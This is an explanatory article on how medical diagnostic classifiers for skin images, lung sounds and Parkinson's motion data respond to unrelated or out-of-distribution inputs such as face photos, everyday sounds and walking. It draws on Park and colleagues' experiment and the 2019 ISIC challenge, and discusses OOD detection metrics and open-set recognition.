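# How medical diagnostic classifiers behave on non-clinical inputs such as face photos, ambient sound and everyday motion data

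## What a diagnostic classifier outputs, and what counts as an unrelated input

A diagnostic classifier is a model that takes a medical recording, such as a close-up of a mole, the sound of a breath or the motion trace of a trembling hand, and returns one label from a fixed list of diagnoses. Most recent ones are neural networks, which are large formulas whose numerical settings a computer adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples. Some classifiers assist doctors, while others run in phone apps and use recordings that members of the public make themselves.

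An unrelated input is data that the developers never meant the classifier to read, such as a photograph of a face sent to a model that classifies moles. Given such an input, the classifier may return a diagnosis, it may assign that diagnosis a high probability, and someone may come to harm by acting on it. Discussions often treat these three problems as one. The first follows almost directly from how developers build these models, but it does not imply the other two, which need separate evidence.

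### From labelled examples to a diagnosis

Developers start with recordings whose diagnosis they already know. For skin classifiers, a common source is HAM10000, a public set of 10,015 images taken through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifying lens for examining skin. *The HAM10000 dataset* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes how the images were collected over 20 years at a university clinic in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. Pathologists had confirmed a little over half of the diagnoses from tissue. The rest were based on follow-up visits, agreement between experts or microscopy of the living skin. The original records had typing errors, different terminologies and several diagnoses for one lesion, so the team merged the diagnoses into seven classes: 6,705 ordinary moles, 1,113 melanomas, 1,099 benign keratoses, 514 basal cell carcinomas, 327 actinic keratoses (scaly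 patches of sun damage, grouped with an early carcinoma), 142 vascular lesions and 115 dermatofibromas.

The network takes in the pixels of an image and puts out one number per label, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little alone. To turn the logits into probabilities, developers usually apply the softmax function, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write in this form:

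$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Here *K* is the number of labels, *z_k* is the logit for label *k*, and *p_k* is that label's probability. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one. With three labels and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives about 67%, 24% and 9%. The classifier returns the label with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

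Training adjusts the network to raise the probability it assigns to each example's correct label. (Formally, it minimises the average negative logarithm of that probability.) Every training example has a correct label on the list, so there are no examples where the right response is to withhold a diagnosis.

For a yes-or-no question one logit is enough. A Parkinson's classifier that Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, examined takes readings from a phone's motion sensor and has a single output of this sort. The sigmoid function converts the logit *z* into the probability *p* of "yes":

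$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid converts a logit of 0 to a 50% probability of "yes", a logit of 3 to about 95%, and a logit of −3 to about 5%. The remaining probability is assigned to "no". The sigmoid is softmax for two labels with one logit fixed at zero, so everything below about softmax also applies to the sigmoid.

"Confidence" is a misleading name for the winning probability because it suggests a judgement about the whole situation, and even a good confidence figure has a narrower meaning. Guo and colleagues call a classifier calibrated if about 80 of every 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Their methods for achieving this assume that the training, adjustment and test data all come from the same distribution, meaning the same source with the same mix of cases. An 80% confidence in melanoma can therefore be well calibrated for dermatoscope images of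 moles but meaningless for a picture of a face.

### A list with no entry for "none of these"

Softmax gives each label on a list a score. The scores add up to one, and one label must score highest. Researchers call such a list a closed label set. A model with seven skin-lesion labels can output only those seven, so it has no label for images that don't show skin.

A "normal" label does not solve this. Park and colleagues' lung-sound classifier has four labels: normal, wheeze, crackle, and wheeze with crackle. Its developers trained it on healthy lungs for the "normal" label, so "normal" means the sound of healthy lungs. If the model labels kitchen noise "normal", the user gets a result of healthy lungs from a recording that contains no lung sounds. The "no" label of a Parkinson's classifier has the same problem.

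Developers can add the missing answer in two common ways. The first is an extra label with its own training examples. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier of surgical instruments on video frames from gallbladder operations, including 1,891 frames without any instrument, labelled "No-Instrument". Such a label covers only what its examples cover, in this case the inside of an abdomen with no tool in view. The second way keeps the list of labels unchanged and adds a score *s* for how familiar the input looks, with a threshold *τ*. The system returns the usual label if *s* is at least *τ* and "unknown" otherwise. Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026) use this rule for brain-wave recordings in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*. They remark that developers of seizure classifiers still typically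 train and test them as if every seizure type met in practice were on the list.

### What accuracy on held-out data leaves out

A defect of this size can survive testing because of where the test data come from. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, explain that developers usually split one collection into a training set from which the network learns, a validation set for monitoring its progress, and a hold-out test set used only at the end. The test images are new to the network, but they went through the same selection as the training images. *Machine learning for medical imaging*, a review of the field's methodological failures, describes randomly splitting a single pool this way as common practice, but argues that test data should match the people on whom a clinic will use the model.

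HAM10000 shows how thorough the selection can be. The source archives also held overview photographs and ordinary close-ups, without reliable labels to tell them apart. Tschandl and colleagues sorted 1,501 images by hand, trained a separate network on them to recognise image types, and ran it over more than 30,000 files. The network classified 98.68% of its test images correctly, and the team removed the remaining overview photographs and close-ups by eye. In a final manual review, they removed pictures that were out of focus, obscured by gel bubbles, or showed clothing, jewellery or tattoos. They also excluded lesions without pigment and lesions of the eye, nail bed and mucous membranes.

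The makers of HAM10000 needed an input check and built a good one. They applied it before any diagnostic classifier was trained on the images, so a developer who downloads the dataset gets the filtered images but not the check itself. Accuracy on a held-out fifth of HAM10000 measures how often a model picks the right one of seven labels when given a clear dermatoscope picture of one of those seven lesion types. Two models could score the same on that test and behave quite differently when given a face. The seven labels don't cover every lesion seen in the clinic either. Tschandl and colleagues report that they cover more than 95% of the pigmented lesions seen at their two sites, so up to one in twenty could fall outside them.

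### Four kinds of unsuitable input

Inputs that resemble the training data are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD), from a slightly blurred X-ray to a picture of a cat. Researchers group OOD inputs in several ways. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses three groups: inputs unrelated to the task, inputs that someone prepared incorrectly, and inputs missing from the training data because of how its makers selected cases, such as an unseen disease. Splitting the second group into bad recordings and good recordings from unfamiliar equipment gives four.

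| Kind of input | Medical example | Distance from the training data | Researchers' term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | A blurred chest X-ray given to a chest X-ray classifier | Near-OOD | Covariate shift |
| Right kind, other device or clinic | Lung sounds from a stethoscope absent from the training data | Near-OOD | Covariate shift, often with label shift |
| Disease outside the label list | An absence seizure given to a classifier taught four other seizure types | Near-OOD | Open-set recognition |
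| Unrelated data | A face photo given to a mole classifier | Far-OOD | Open-set recognition |

Near-OOD data are of the right kind but differ in device, clinic, quality or disease. Far-OOD data are of another kind altogether.

Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, an X-ray showing pneumonia should still be labelled pneumonia if its contrast is poor. The shift can still make a classifier perform worse. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* reports that a classifier's performance dropped considerably on images of insufficient quality, and warns that clinics may not routinely check image quality once a model is in use.

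Label shift means that the mix of diagnoses changes. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 masses in the test set from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third collection. A model that has learned the proportions at one site will apply them at the next. Some authors use the term more broadly. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat "label shift" as another name for semantic shift, which includes the appearance of classes absent from training, so readers have to check which sense a paper uses.

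Open-set recognition is, strictly, the task of sorting inputs that belong to known classes and rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. Park and colleagues use the term for any test data whose true class is not on the list of known classes, which includes both an unlisted disease and a face photo. The difference matters to patients because someone with an unlisted disease needs a doctor, while someone who submitted a face photo needs to take another photograph.

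Researchers disagree about where the borders lie, and one of these disagreements matters in practice. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on everyday images, counts an input as OOD only if its class is new, and treats changes of lighting or style as something the classifier should handle. Gutbrod and colleagues also put data from another scanner in a separate category, "covariate-shifted in-distribution", but they argue that a medical detector should flag such data, because training data are often too scarce for a model to cope with the change. It is therefore an open question whether software should refuse a sound from an unfamiliar stethoscope. Refusing such recordings guards against silent errors but also turns away patients whose recordings are usable.

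Medical images of the wrong type are also hard to categorize. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) imagine a chest X-ray classifier that receives a CT slice from a patient with one of the listed lung conditions. Because the correct label is on the list, this is covariate shift by the usual definitions, as a low-contrast X-ray would be, even though the model has some chance of classifying the X-ray correctly and no chance with the CT slice. They propose a third term, contextual shift, for a mismatch in imaging method or body part, and they include all non-medical images under it. There is little disagreement that any prediction on a non-medical image would be meaningless and that the system should reject the input.

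### Two measures of an OOD detector

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how far an input lies from the training data. Researchers compare detectors by mixing valid inputs with OOD inputs and measuring how well the scores separate the two. In the examples below, a higher score means the input is closer to the training data.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen valid input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) note in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC involves no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods. A working product does need a threshold, and TNR at 95% TPR measures how well a detector performs at a specific one. The true positive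 rate (TPR) is the share of valid inputs that the detector lets through, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of OOD inputs that it stops. The tester sets the threshold so that 95% of valid inputs pass, then measures the share of OOD inputs that the detector stops. Some papers instead report the share of OOD inputs that it lets through, which is 100% minus the TNR.

The AUROC and the TNR can differ widely for the same detector. Suppose a detector scores 100 valid mole images and 100 face photos. Eighty of the mole images score 9, the other twenty score between 1 and 3, and every face scores 5. A random mole image outscores a random face 80% of the time, so the AUROC is 80%, which looks reasonable. But to accept 95 of the mole images, the threshold has to drop below 3, which also lets every face through, so the TNR is zero. A threshold of 6 would reject every face, but it would also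 reject one in five valid images. Park and colleagues report a similar result for face photos, with an AUROC of 80.45% and a TNR of 0% under one scoring method based on the logits.

Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, so a product's developers have to supply that figure. If 10 of 1,000 submissions are unrelated, a threshold that passes 95% of valid inputs will reject about 50 valid ones, even if it catches all 10 unrelated ones.

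### When patients make the recordings

In a clinic, people informally do much of the input checking. The nurse knows to put the dermatoscope on the mole, and the doctor who reads the result can usually look at the image too. Park and colleagues contrast this with consumer apps, whose users may photograph a mole in bad light or send something irrelevant by mistake or through a misunderstanding. Cao and colleagues make the related point that a usable tool should fail gracefully when its end users make errors.

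Some of these errors would be obvious to the patient too. Few people would believe a mole diagnosis printed under a portrait. A sound file or a motion trace is harder to inspect, and someone who walked around during a test meant for a resting hand may not realize that the recording is useless. This reasoning suggests that such errors are likely but gives no estimate of how often they occur. Even so, it led Park and colleagues to test three medical classifiers on inputs that included faces, everyday sounds and ordinary physical activity.

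## Faces, everyday sounds and walking: the experiment on three medical classifiers

Park and colleagues took classifiers for skin images, lung sounds and phone movement from published research. They measured each classifier's accuracy on data from its usual source, then gave it data from other sources and examined the labels it assigned. Some of the data from other sources was medical, and some was unrelated to any disease.

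### Three classifiers and their training data

The skin classifier is a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network of a type developed for everyday photographs. Park and colleagues trained it on HAM10000, with the dataset's seven lesion types as labels, and kept a fifth of the images for testing. It classified 92.05% of those test images correctly. Ordinary moles make up about 67% of HAM10000, so a program that always answered "mole" would be right about two-thirds of the time.

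A team at Microsoft had already trained the lung-sound classifier. *RespireNet* (Gairola, Tom and colleagues, 2020) describes how it converts a recording into an image and classifies it. Software first reduces the recording to 4,000 samples per second, filters it to remove heartbeats and background speech, and rescales the signal to a standard range. It then draws a mel-spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis, pitch along the other, and brightness showing the strength of each pitch. ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, uses this picture to divide the probability among the four labels. A wheeze is a continuous high-pitched sound that lasts more than 80 milliseconds, and a crackle is a burst of roughly 5 to 15 milliseconds with no musical tone.

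Its training data, the ICBHI 2017 collection, contain 920 recordings of 126 patients from hospitals in Portugal and Greece. Experts marked the start and end of each breath and labelled it. *Deep learning-based lung sound analysis for intelligent stethoscope* reports 3,642 normal breaths, 1,864 with crackles, 886 with wheezes and 506 with both.

Park and colleagues measured an accuracy of 78.50% on this collection, which is higher than the results from the model's makers, Gairola and colleagues, would suggest. Gairola and colleagues reported that their best version correctly labelled 83.3% of normal breaths and 53.7% of abnormal ones, or about 69% overall given the mix of breaths in ICBHI. A different division into training and test data could explain the gap, since Gairola and colleagues found that their results varied with the split. Some of the test recordings may also have been among those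 the downloaded model was trained on. Park and colleagues don't say whether they used the original split.

The Parkinson's classifier is much smaller. It has five convolutional layers, which slide short filters along the time axis of a motion recording, and a single yes-or-no output. Park and colleagues trained it on data from mPower, a study in which people recorded themselves with their own phones. They used 30-second accelerometer readings, which measure acceleration in three directions, from 3,100 people at rest. The classifier's accuracy on held-out mPower data was 82.01%.

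The design had won a public competition, which Sieberts, Schaff and colleagues describe in *Crowdsourcing digital health measures to predict Parkinson's disease severity* (2021). In the full mPower test, people walked away, walked back and stood still, so the readings at rest are one part of a longer recording. The winning entry reached an AUROC of 0.868 for separating people with Parkinson's from people without it, compared with 0.627 for a simple model that used only age and gender. The labels came from the participants, who reported whether a professional had diagnosed them. A network that learns from labels like these can use anything in the recording that separates diagnosed from undiagnosed people, not only tremor, although Park and colleagues describe the classifier as a tremor detector.

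### The eleven datasets

For each classifier, Park and colleagues included at least one dataset that resembled the training data and at least one that did not. The accuracy figures are below.

| Classifier | Test data | Content | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | HAM10000 | Held-out dermatoscope images from the training source | 92.05% |
| Skin lesions | ISIC 2017 | 2,000 dermatoscope images, labelled benign or malignant | 74.00% |
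| Skin lesions | Face | Frontal photographs of 102 adults | Not applicable |
| Skin lesions | CIFAR-10 | Small photographs of animals and vehicles | Not applicable |
| Lung sounds | ICBHI 2017 | Held-out breaths from the training source | 78.50% |
| Lung sounds | Stethoscope | 336 chest recordings from another collection | 2.10% |
| Lung sounds | AudioSet | Soundtracks of YouTube videos | Not applicable |
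| Parkinson's | mPower | Held-out readings from the training source | 82.01% |
| Parkinson's | Kaggle Parkinson's | Healthy people imitating the movements of patients | 26.67% |
| Parkinson's | MotionSense | 24 people walking, jogging, sitting, standing and so on | 45.83% |
| Parkinson's | MHEALTH | 10 people standing, sitting, walking, cycling and so on | 10.00% |

Accuracy is "not applicable" where none of the classifier's labels could be correct. The motion datasets have an accuracy figure because the people in MotionSense and MHEALTH were healthy, so "no Parkinson's" counts as correct. Even there, accuracy is an odd measure of how well the classifier handled the input, because a program that ignored its input and always output "no Parkinson's" would score 100% on both datasets.

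Park and colleagues summarise the three medical comparisons as a loss of 18 to 76 percentage points. The smallest loss, on ISIC 2017, is hard to interpret because the dataset's labels differ from the classifier's. ISIC 2017 labels melanoma as malignant and both moles and seborrheic keratosis (a common harmless growth) as benign, while the classifier outputs one of seven lesion types. The paper does not give the rule for converting the seven types to the two labels, such as how to count an output of "basal cell carcinoma". Guessing would also be right far more often with two possible answers than with seven.

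### Faces, animals and laughter

The skin classifier labelled all 102 faces as vascular lesions, which are usually harmless marks or growths made up of blood vessels. Vascular lesions make up only about 1.4% of HAM10000, its training data, so the classifier was not simply choosing the most common label. Something about the face photographs consistently led it to this rare one.

The skin classifier labelled all 102 face photographs "vascular lesion", which gives a 95% interval of about 96% to 100% for the underlying rate on similar photographs. But all the photographs came from one research collection and showed adults facing the camera. A selfie taken at an angle in dim light might get a different label. Park and colleagues report no comparison between training runs, so a second copy of the network might also label the same photographs differently. The experiment shows that a skin classifier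 can give the same diagnosis to a whole class of photographs unrelated to its task, but it is much weaker evidence that skin classifiers in general would give the label "vascular lesion".

CIFAR-10 is a standard test set for image recognition, with 6,000 pictures each of airplanes, cars, trucks, ships, cats, dogs, horses, birds, deer and frogs. The classifier assigned these pictures to various lesion types. Park and colleagues don't report how many it labeled as melanoma and how many as ordinary moles, which would matter because a user might rush to a doctor after a melanoma result but do nothing after an ordinary mole result.

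For sound, Park and colleagues report, again without counts, that the lung classifier labelled ordinary events such as speech, walking and laughing as lung sounds such as crackles or wheezes. The clips came from AudioSet, a collection of millions of labelled YouTube soundtracks, and they used a portion containing breathing, coughing and wheezing to help build their test set. If some of those clips went into the test, "wheeze" would be a reasonable answer for a few of them, even though they were recorded from videos and not with a stethoscope. This wouldn't affect the finding about speech and laughter, but the AudioSet test would not be purely a test of unrelated sounds.

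### How many healthy people got a Parkinson's label

Park and colleagues write that the Parkinson's classifier labelled a significant portion of healthy people's physical activity as Parkinson's disease. They don't give the proportion, but readers can infer one from the accuracy figures.

MotionSense has 24 participants, and 11 divided by 24 is 45.83%. MHEALTH has 10, and one divided by 10 is 10.00%. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because a percentage with two decimals can take 10,001 values between 0 and 100, and only 25 of them correspond to a whole number of people out of 24, and only 11 to a whole number out of 10. So the classifier probably gave one answer per person and labelled 13 of the 24 people in MotionSense and 9 of the 10 in MHEALTH as having Parkinson's.

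This is an inference, and two recordings per person would also fit, since 22 out of 48 is 45.83% too. If the count is right, the samples are very small. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from about 35% to 72% for MotionSense and from about 60% to 98% for MHEALTH.

The MotionSense result is therefore consistent with random guessing. The MHEALTH result is harder to explain that way, because a fair coin would land heads at least nine times in ten tosses only about 1% of the time. Both error rates are well above the classifier's 18% on mPower, although that figure includes both healthy people labeled as having Parkinson's and patients who were not.

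The published figures don't show whether walking caused the wrong Parkinson's labels. Both datasets also include sitting and standing, which are closer to the rest condition in the training data. Park and colleagues don't separate the results by activity or say which part of each person's recording they used. Nearly all of the wrong labels could have come from vigorous movement, or carrying the phone differently could have been enough to cause them while the person stood still.

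The people in the Kaggle Parkinson's data are healthy and were imitating patients' movements, so it is unclear whether the correct answer should be "Parkinson's" or "no Parkinson's", and the paper does not specify. An accuracy of 26.67% means that the classifier labelled about a quarter of the imitations as Parkinson's if the first answer is correct, or nearly three quarters if the second is. In either case, the figure does not show how well the classifier would work for new patients, because the dataset contains no patients.

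### An accuracy of 2.10% on real lung sounds

The lung classifier did much worse than chance on data it should have been able to handle. On 336 recordings of real lungs, with normal breathing, wheezes and crackles, it was right 2.10% of the time, or on about seven recordings. Picking one of the four labels at random would be right 25% of the time, or on about 84.

The shortfall is far too large to be chance, even though the recordings are not independent. *A dataset of lung sounds recorded from the chest wall* (Fraiwan, Khassawneh and Ibnian, 2021) describes 112 patients and three filter settings on the stethoscope. Three times 112 is 336, so the collection appears to hold each patient's sounds in three versions. With only 112 independent recordings, guessing would still give about 28 correct answers, while 2.10% of 112 is only two or three.

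Park and colleagues interpret the losses on the medical datasets as sensitivity to small changes, such as a different device or environment. The device alone can't explain the loss on the recordings from Fraiwan and colleagues, who used a 3M Littmann 3200 electronic stethoscope. The same model is one of the four devices in ICBHI, where it accounts for 9% of the samples. The classifier was therefore trained on relatively few samples from this stethoscope, and Gairola and colleagues found that accuracy on abnormal breaths was lower for devices with fewer training samples. To address this, they made four copies of the network and adjusted each to one device. Park and colleagues don't say which copy they used.

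The two collections differ in other ways. The filters on Fraiwan and colleagues' stethoscope cover 20 to 200 Hz, 100 to 500 Hz or 50 to 500 Hz, while wheezes can reach 2,500 Hz. Their recordings last 5 to 30 seconds and can include several breaths, whereas the classifier was trained on single breaths that lasted 2.7 seconds on average. These differences would make the task harder, but difficulty alone should bring performance down to about chance, and this classifier did much worse than that.

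An accuracy close to zero usually has a systematic cause. The classifier may have given nearly every recording the same label, one that was rare in the new data. Or the label codes of the two collections may not have matched, which would make even a good classifier score close to zero. Nobody has published a test of either possibility, so the 2.10% is poor evidence of how changing the stethoscope affects the classifier.

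Later work suggests a smaller loss. *Quality Adaptive Angular Margin Learning for Respiratory Sound Classification* (2026) compares four methods trained on ICBHI. They scored 61.71% to 63.54% on ICBHI and 51.01% to 56.29% on a second collection, SPRSound.

The drop of six to eleven points can't be compared directly with Park and colleagues' 76, because the two measures differ. The score here is the average of two accuracies, one for normal sounds and one for abnormal sounds, so a program that always answered "normal" would score 50%. The four methods did only slightly better than that on SPRSound. One of them, SG-SCL, labelled 81.06% of the normal sounds correctly but only 22.62% of the abnormal ones, about half its rate on ICBHI. The average partly hides this loss of accuracy on abnormal sounds, which is serious for someone with a lung disease.

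### Labels without probabilities

Park and colleagues report which labels the classifiers chose but not their probabilities, so the published results don't support saying that the classifiers "confidently" diagnosed faces and laughter.

Readers can infer very little about the probability behind a label from the label alone. With seven labels, the top label's probability can be as low as just over one seventh (14.3%), and with four, just over 25%. For the Parkinson's classifier, with the usual cut-off, anything above 50% counts as a yes. Each of the 102 vascular lesion labels could have had a probability of 99% or 20%, and the published result would be the same. Users might well become suspicious if an app showed them the 20%.

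Later in the paper, Park and colleagues use the classifiers' logits in one of three methods for detecting unsuitable inputs. This method adds up the exponentials of all the logits and takes the logarithm, so the score depends on the logits' overall size. Adding 10 to every logit would change the score but leave the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the method's results can't fill the gap.

The experiment also doesn't measure harm. Nobody received a diagnosis from these tests, and the paper's separate user study relied on hypothetical results. Park and colleagues point to user errors that could cause failures like those in the experiment, such as recording the lungs badly and picking up the sound of the room instead. Moving at the wrong moment is especially easy in a test like mPower's, where people walk and then stand still. But the three classifiers were research models without an app.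 A finished product might show an outline to help the user frame the mole, or reject a recording that is too loud.

### Coughs, tremors and daily life

Park and colleagues' classifiers were trained without any data from everyday life. Some later systems were trained with such data, and their results suggest that including it makes a large difference, at least for movement.

Timmermans, Terranova and colleagues (2025), in *A generalizable and open-source algorithm for real-life monitoring of tremor*, built a tremor detector for a wrist-worn sensor. They recorded 24 people with Parkinson's and 24 without it at home during unscripted activities, and labelled the recordings from video. The detector therefore learned from examples of people walking, cycling and washing dishes without a tremor. It learned to detect tremor, which is different from diagnosing Parkinson's because about a quarter of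 people with the disease have no tremor.

The software divides the signal into short windows and decides whether each one contains tremor. It then discards detections outside the range of 3 to 7 oscillations per second, which is typical of Parkinson's tremor at rest, and those in which the arm is clearly moving for another reason. The researchers tested each person with a version of the detector trained only on data from the others. For the 24 people without Parkinson's, it correctly reported no tremor in 99% of windows on average. The remaining errors came from brushing teeth, washing hands or dishes, stirring tea, nodding and typing, which have a rhythm similar to tremor.

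During walking, the detector made no false detections, but it also found only about 1% of the real tremor, compared with 62% while patients sat. This is partly because the software discards windows when the arm is swinging, a sensible choice for a device that people wear all day. Park and colleagues' Parkinson's classifier could not discard inputs and could only output yes or no.

The 99% is a share of windows lasting a few seconds, while the 9 out of 10 in MHEALTH is probably a share of healthy people, so the two can't be compared directly. A 14-hour day contains 12,600 four-second windows, so an error rate of 1% would produce about 126 false detections a day, or a little over eight minutes of supposed tremor. If a single detection were enough for a diagnosis, nearly every healthy person would be diagnosed.

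Timmermans and colleagues avoid this by adding up the detections over a week. They also tested the detector on a larger group who wore a different device for two weeks, including 50 people without Parkinson's. For nine out of ten of those 50, it reported tremor less than about 3.5% of the time that the arm was inactive. The researchers treat detections at rates below this level as possibly false, and measure the strength of a person's tremor only when their rate is above it.

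Such results don't always carry over to new data. Timmermans and colleagues mention an earlier tremor detector that correctly dismissed 94.2% of tremor-free data in its original study but 89.8% when another team tested it on their own recordings. More recently, Martinez, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Accelerometry-Based Tremor Detection During Daily Living*, reported that their method can also tell voluntary activity from tremor second by second. Like Park and colleagues' classifier, it uses an accelerometer, so the sensor probably didn't cause the earlier failure.

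For sound, the closest equivalent is a cough detector, because it has a "not cough" label for everything else. This gives it a correct answer for speech, which Park and colleagues' lung classifier lacked. *SECURE-AI* (2026) examines a cough detector that also works from spectrograms and reports a cough when the probability reaches 0.7. Coughs appear in a spectrogram as short bursts across many pitches, while speech and background noise usually look more continuous. The detector makes more errors when these patterns overlap. A program that goes on to diagnose the coughs it finds can also get the diagnosis wrong. *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize* (2026) reports that models that screen for tuberculosis from coughs don't generalize from one dataset to another.

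Speech is also used to detect Parkinson's. *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?* (2026) tests classifiers on speech that differs from their training data. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on patients and on healthy people, fell by 12.5 points when the recording conditions changed and by 16.3 points with a different collection of recordings. The classifiers could still distinguish people with Parkinson's from healthy people moderately well, but not from people with dementia. Most studies of this kind compare patients only with healthy volunteers, so a classifier that detects any abnormal speech can do well in them.

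## Skin classifiers shown diseases they were never taught

Skin classifiers often receive the kind of photo they were built for, but showing a disease that is missing from their labels. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses cases from a remote dermatology service, where the 26 most common conditions accounted for about 80% of cases. Hundreds of rarer conditions made up the other 20%, some with only a single case, far too few for a network to learn from. HAM10000's seven labels come closer to full coverage, but only of pigmented lesions, so they leave out eczema, acne and hair loss.

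The largest test on unlisted skin diseases involved 129 algorithms, and their developers knew in advance that such diseases would appear.

### The 2019 ISIC challenge

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) maintains a public archive of dermatoscope images and holds contests for classifying them. For its 2019 contest, it released 25,331 training images in eight categories: the lesion types of HAM10000 plus squamous cell carcinoma, another skin cancer (ISIC, 2019). The rules warned that the test would include a ninth category, absent from the training images, for which the correct answer was "None of the others". Each team's score was its average accuracy across the nine categories, so recognising an unlisted disease counted as much as recognising melanoma.

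*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) analysed the entries, which included 129 image-only algorithms from 64 teams. Each of these algorithms classified 8,238 test images. The unlisted images mostly showed scars and harmless inflammatory diseases such as eczema and psoriasis, with some infections, benign growths and normal variations in skin colour.

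Median accuracy on these images was 1%, compared with 65% on melanomas and 84% on moles. The 25 best algorithms averaged 11%, but the overall winner scored 1.6%.

The top 25 algorithms gave the ninth answer to 11% of the unlisted images. Combalia and colleagues note that a random choice among nine answers would be right about as often. The comparison is a little harsh, because the algorithms weren't choosing at random. In the eight taught categories, they gave the ninth answer less often, from 2% of the time for moles to 8% for squamous cell carcinomas. They had some ability to tell unlisted diseases from listed ones, but they rarely gave the ninth answer even when it was correct.

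### Why the ninth answer went unused

*Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data* (Gessert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the winning team trained its networks on a ninth class, made up of 353 web images of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other harmless changes. The team hoped the networks would learn to put anything unfamiliar into this class. They didn't measure whether this worked before the contest, because they couldn't know whether their web images resembled the organisers' unlisted ones.

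The probabilities for the ninth class separated unlisted images from listed ones with an AUROC of 77.5%, but the ninth class almost never had the largest probability, so it was almost never the chosen label. A version that also used the patient's age, sex and lesion location did worse, with an AUROC of 61.2%. The web images came without these details, and Gessert and colleagues think the networks learned to associate the ninth class with missing information.

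In the team's own tests, its networks averaged 72.5% across the eight taught categories. In the contest, they averaged 63.6% across nine. Leaving out the ninth category, which they had not been taught, raises the contest figure to about 71%, so that category accounts for most of the drop.

Another team tried to use the networks' doubt as a signal. Pacheco, Ali and Trappenberg (2019), in *Skin cancer detection based on deep learning and entropy*, whose entry came third, calculated the entropy *h* of the probabilities *p_k* for each image:

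$$h = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability and 3 when eight labels share it equally. The team expected unlisted diseases to produce high values. At first the rule flagged many ordinary lesions as unknown, because the networks divided the probability between conditions that can look alike, such as moles and melanomas, or basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas. Pacheco and colleagues then added a check that compared each image's probabilities with the typical pattern for correct and incorrect answers. The revised rule flagged 944 test images with one group of networks and 579 with another. The team's alternative, a network that recognised patches of plain skin, flagged 45. The team didn't have the correct answers, so it couldn't tell which count was closest to the truth. It called outlier detection the most difficult part of the task.

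The contest's results are in one respect stronger evidence than the face-photo experiment, because its algorithms had a label for "none of these", which the skin classifier in that experiment lacked. The scoring rewarded using the label, and experienced teams worked on the problem, but they still failed.

The organisers' task was arguably unfair because they provided no examples at all, while developers of a real product can collect some. Guha Roy and colleagues did so, training on some rare conditions and testing on others. Still, no developer can collect examples of every disease, and the 353 web images show that a plausible selection may not be enough.

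### Harmless conditions labelled as cancer

The top 25 algorithms labelled 47.1% of the unlisted images as cancer: 32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma. Combalia and colleagues think colour is the likely reason, since basal cell carcinomas are pink and so were most of the unlisted lesions. The algorithms labelled 44% of scars as basal cell carcinoma, which fits this explanation. For normal variations in skin colour, which include dark patches, the most common wrong answer was melanoma, at 31%.

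If doctors had relied on these labels alone, they might have biopsied nearly half of the patients with these mostly harmless conditions. This estimate is a projection from test images, and no doctor acted on the results. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026), a review that cites the contest, warns that a system may "produce a confident answer when deferral would be safer". That may well be true, but the contest's published results don't show how confident the algorithms were.

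### Merkel cell carcinoma and other rare cancers

When a classifier was never taught a particular cancer, the greater danger is that it will label the cancer harmless and delay treatment. Lloyd Steele of Queen Mary University of London and his colleagues tested two models on Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare and fast-growing skin cancer, and amelanotic melanoma, which lacks the usual dark pigment. According to HealthDay News (2021), the images included 28 of Merkel cell carcinoma, 35 of amelanotic melanoma and 53 of two harmless growths, seborrheic keratosis and hemangioma.

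One model, available only for research, returned a ranked list of diagnoses. ecancer's *Study finds direct-to-consumer skin cancer detection apps are failing* (2021) reports that Merkel cell carcinoma was not among the model's top five for any of the 28 images. This raises the possibility that the developers never trained the model on this disease. The published accounts don't establish whether Merkel cell carcinoma was one of the labels the model could return. If it wasn't, the model could not have identified the disease in any image; otherwise, the model was very bad at recognizing it.

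The other model was a consumer app that rated lesions by risk. It was a certified medical device and was advertised as able to diagnose 95% of skin cancers. According to esanum's *Skin cancer detection apps disappoint in rare lesion recognition*, it rated 5 of the 28 Merkel cell carcinomas and 8 of the 35 amelanotic melanomas as low-risk. A risk rating has an advantage over a diagnosis here, because "high risk" can be correct even for a cancer the classifier has no category for. But the app also rated 62% of the harmless growths as high-risk, so a high-risk rating was only about 1.3 times as likely for one of these cancers as for a harmless growth.

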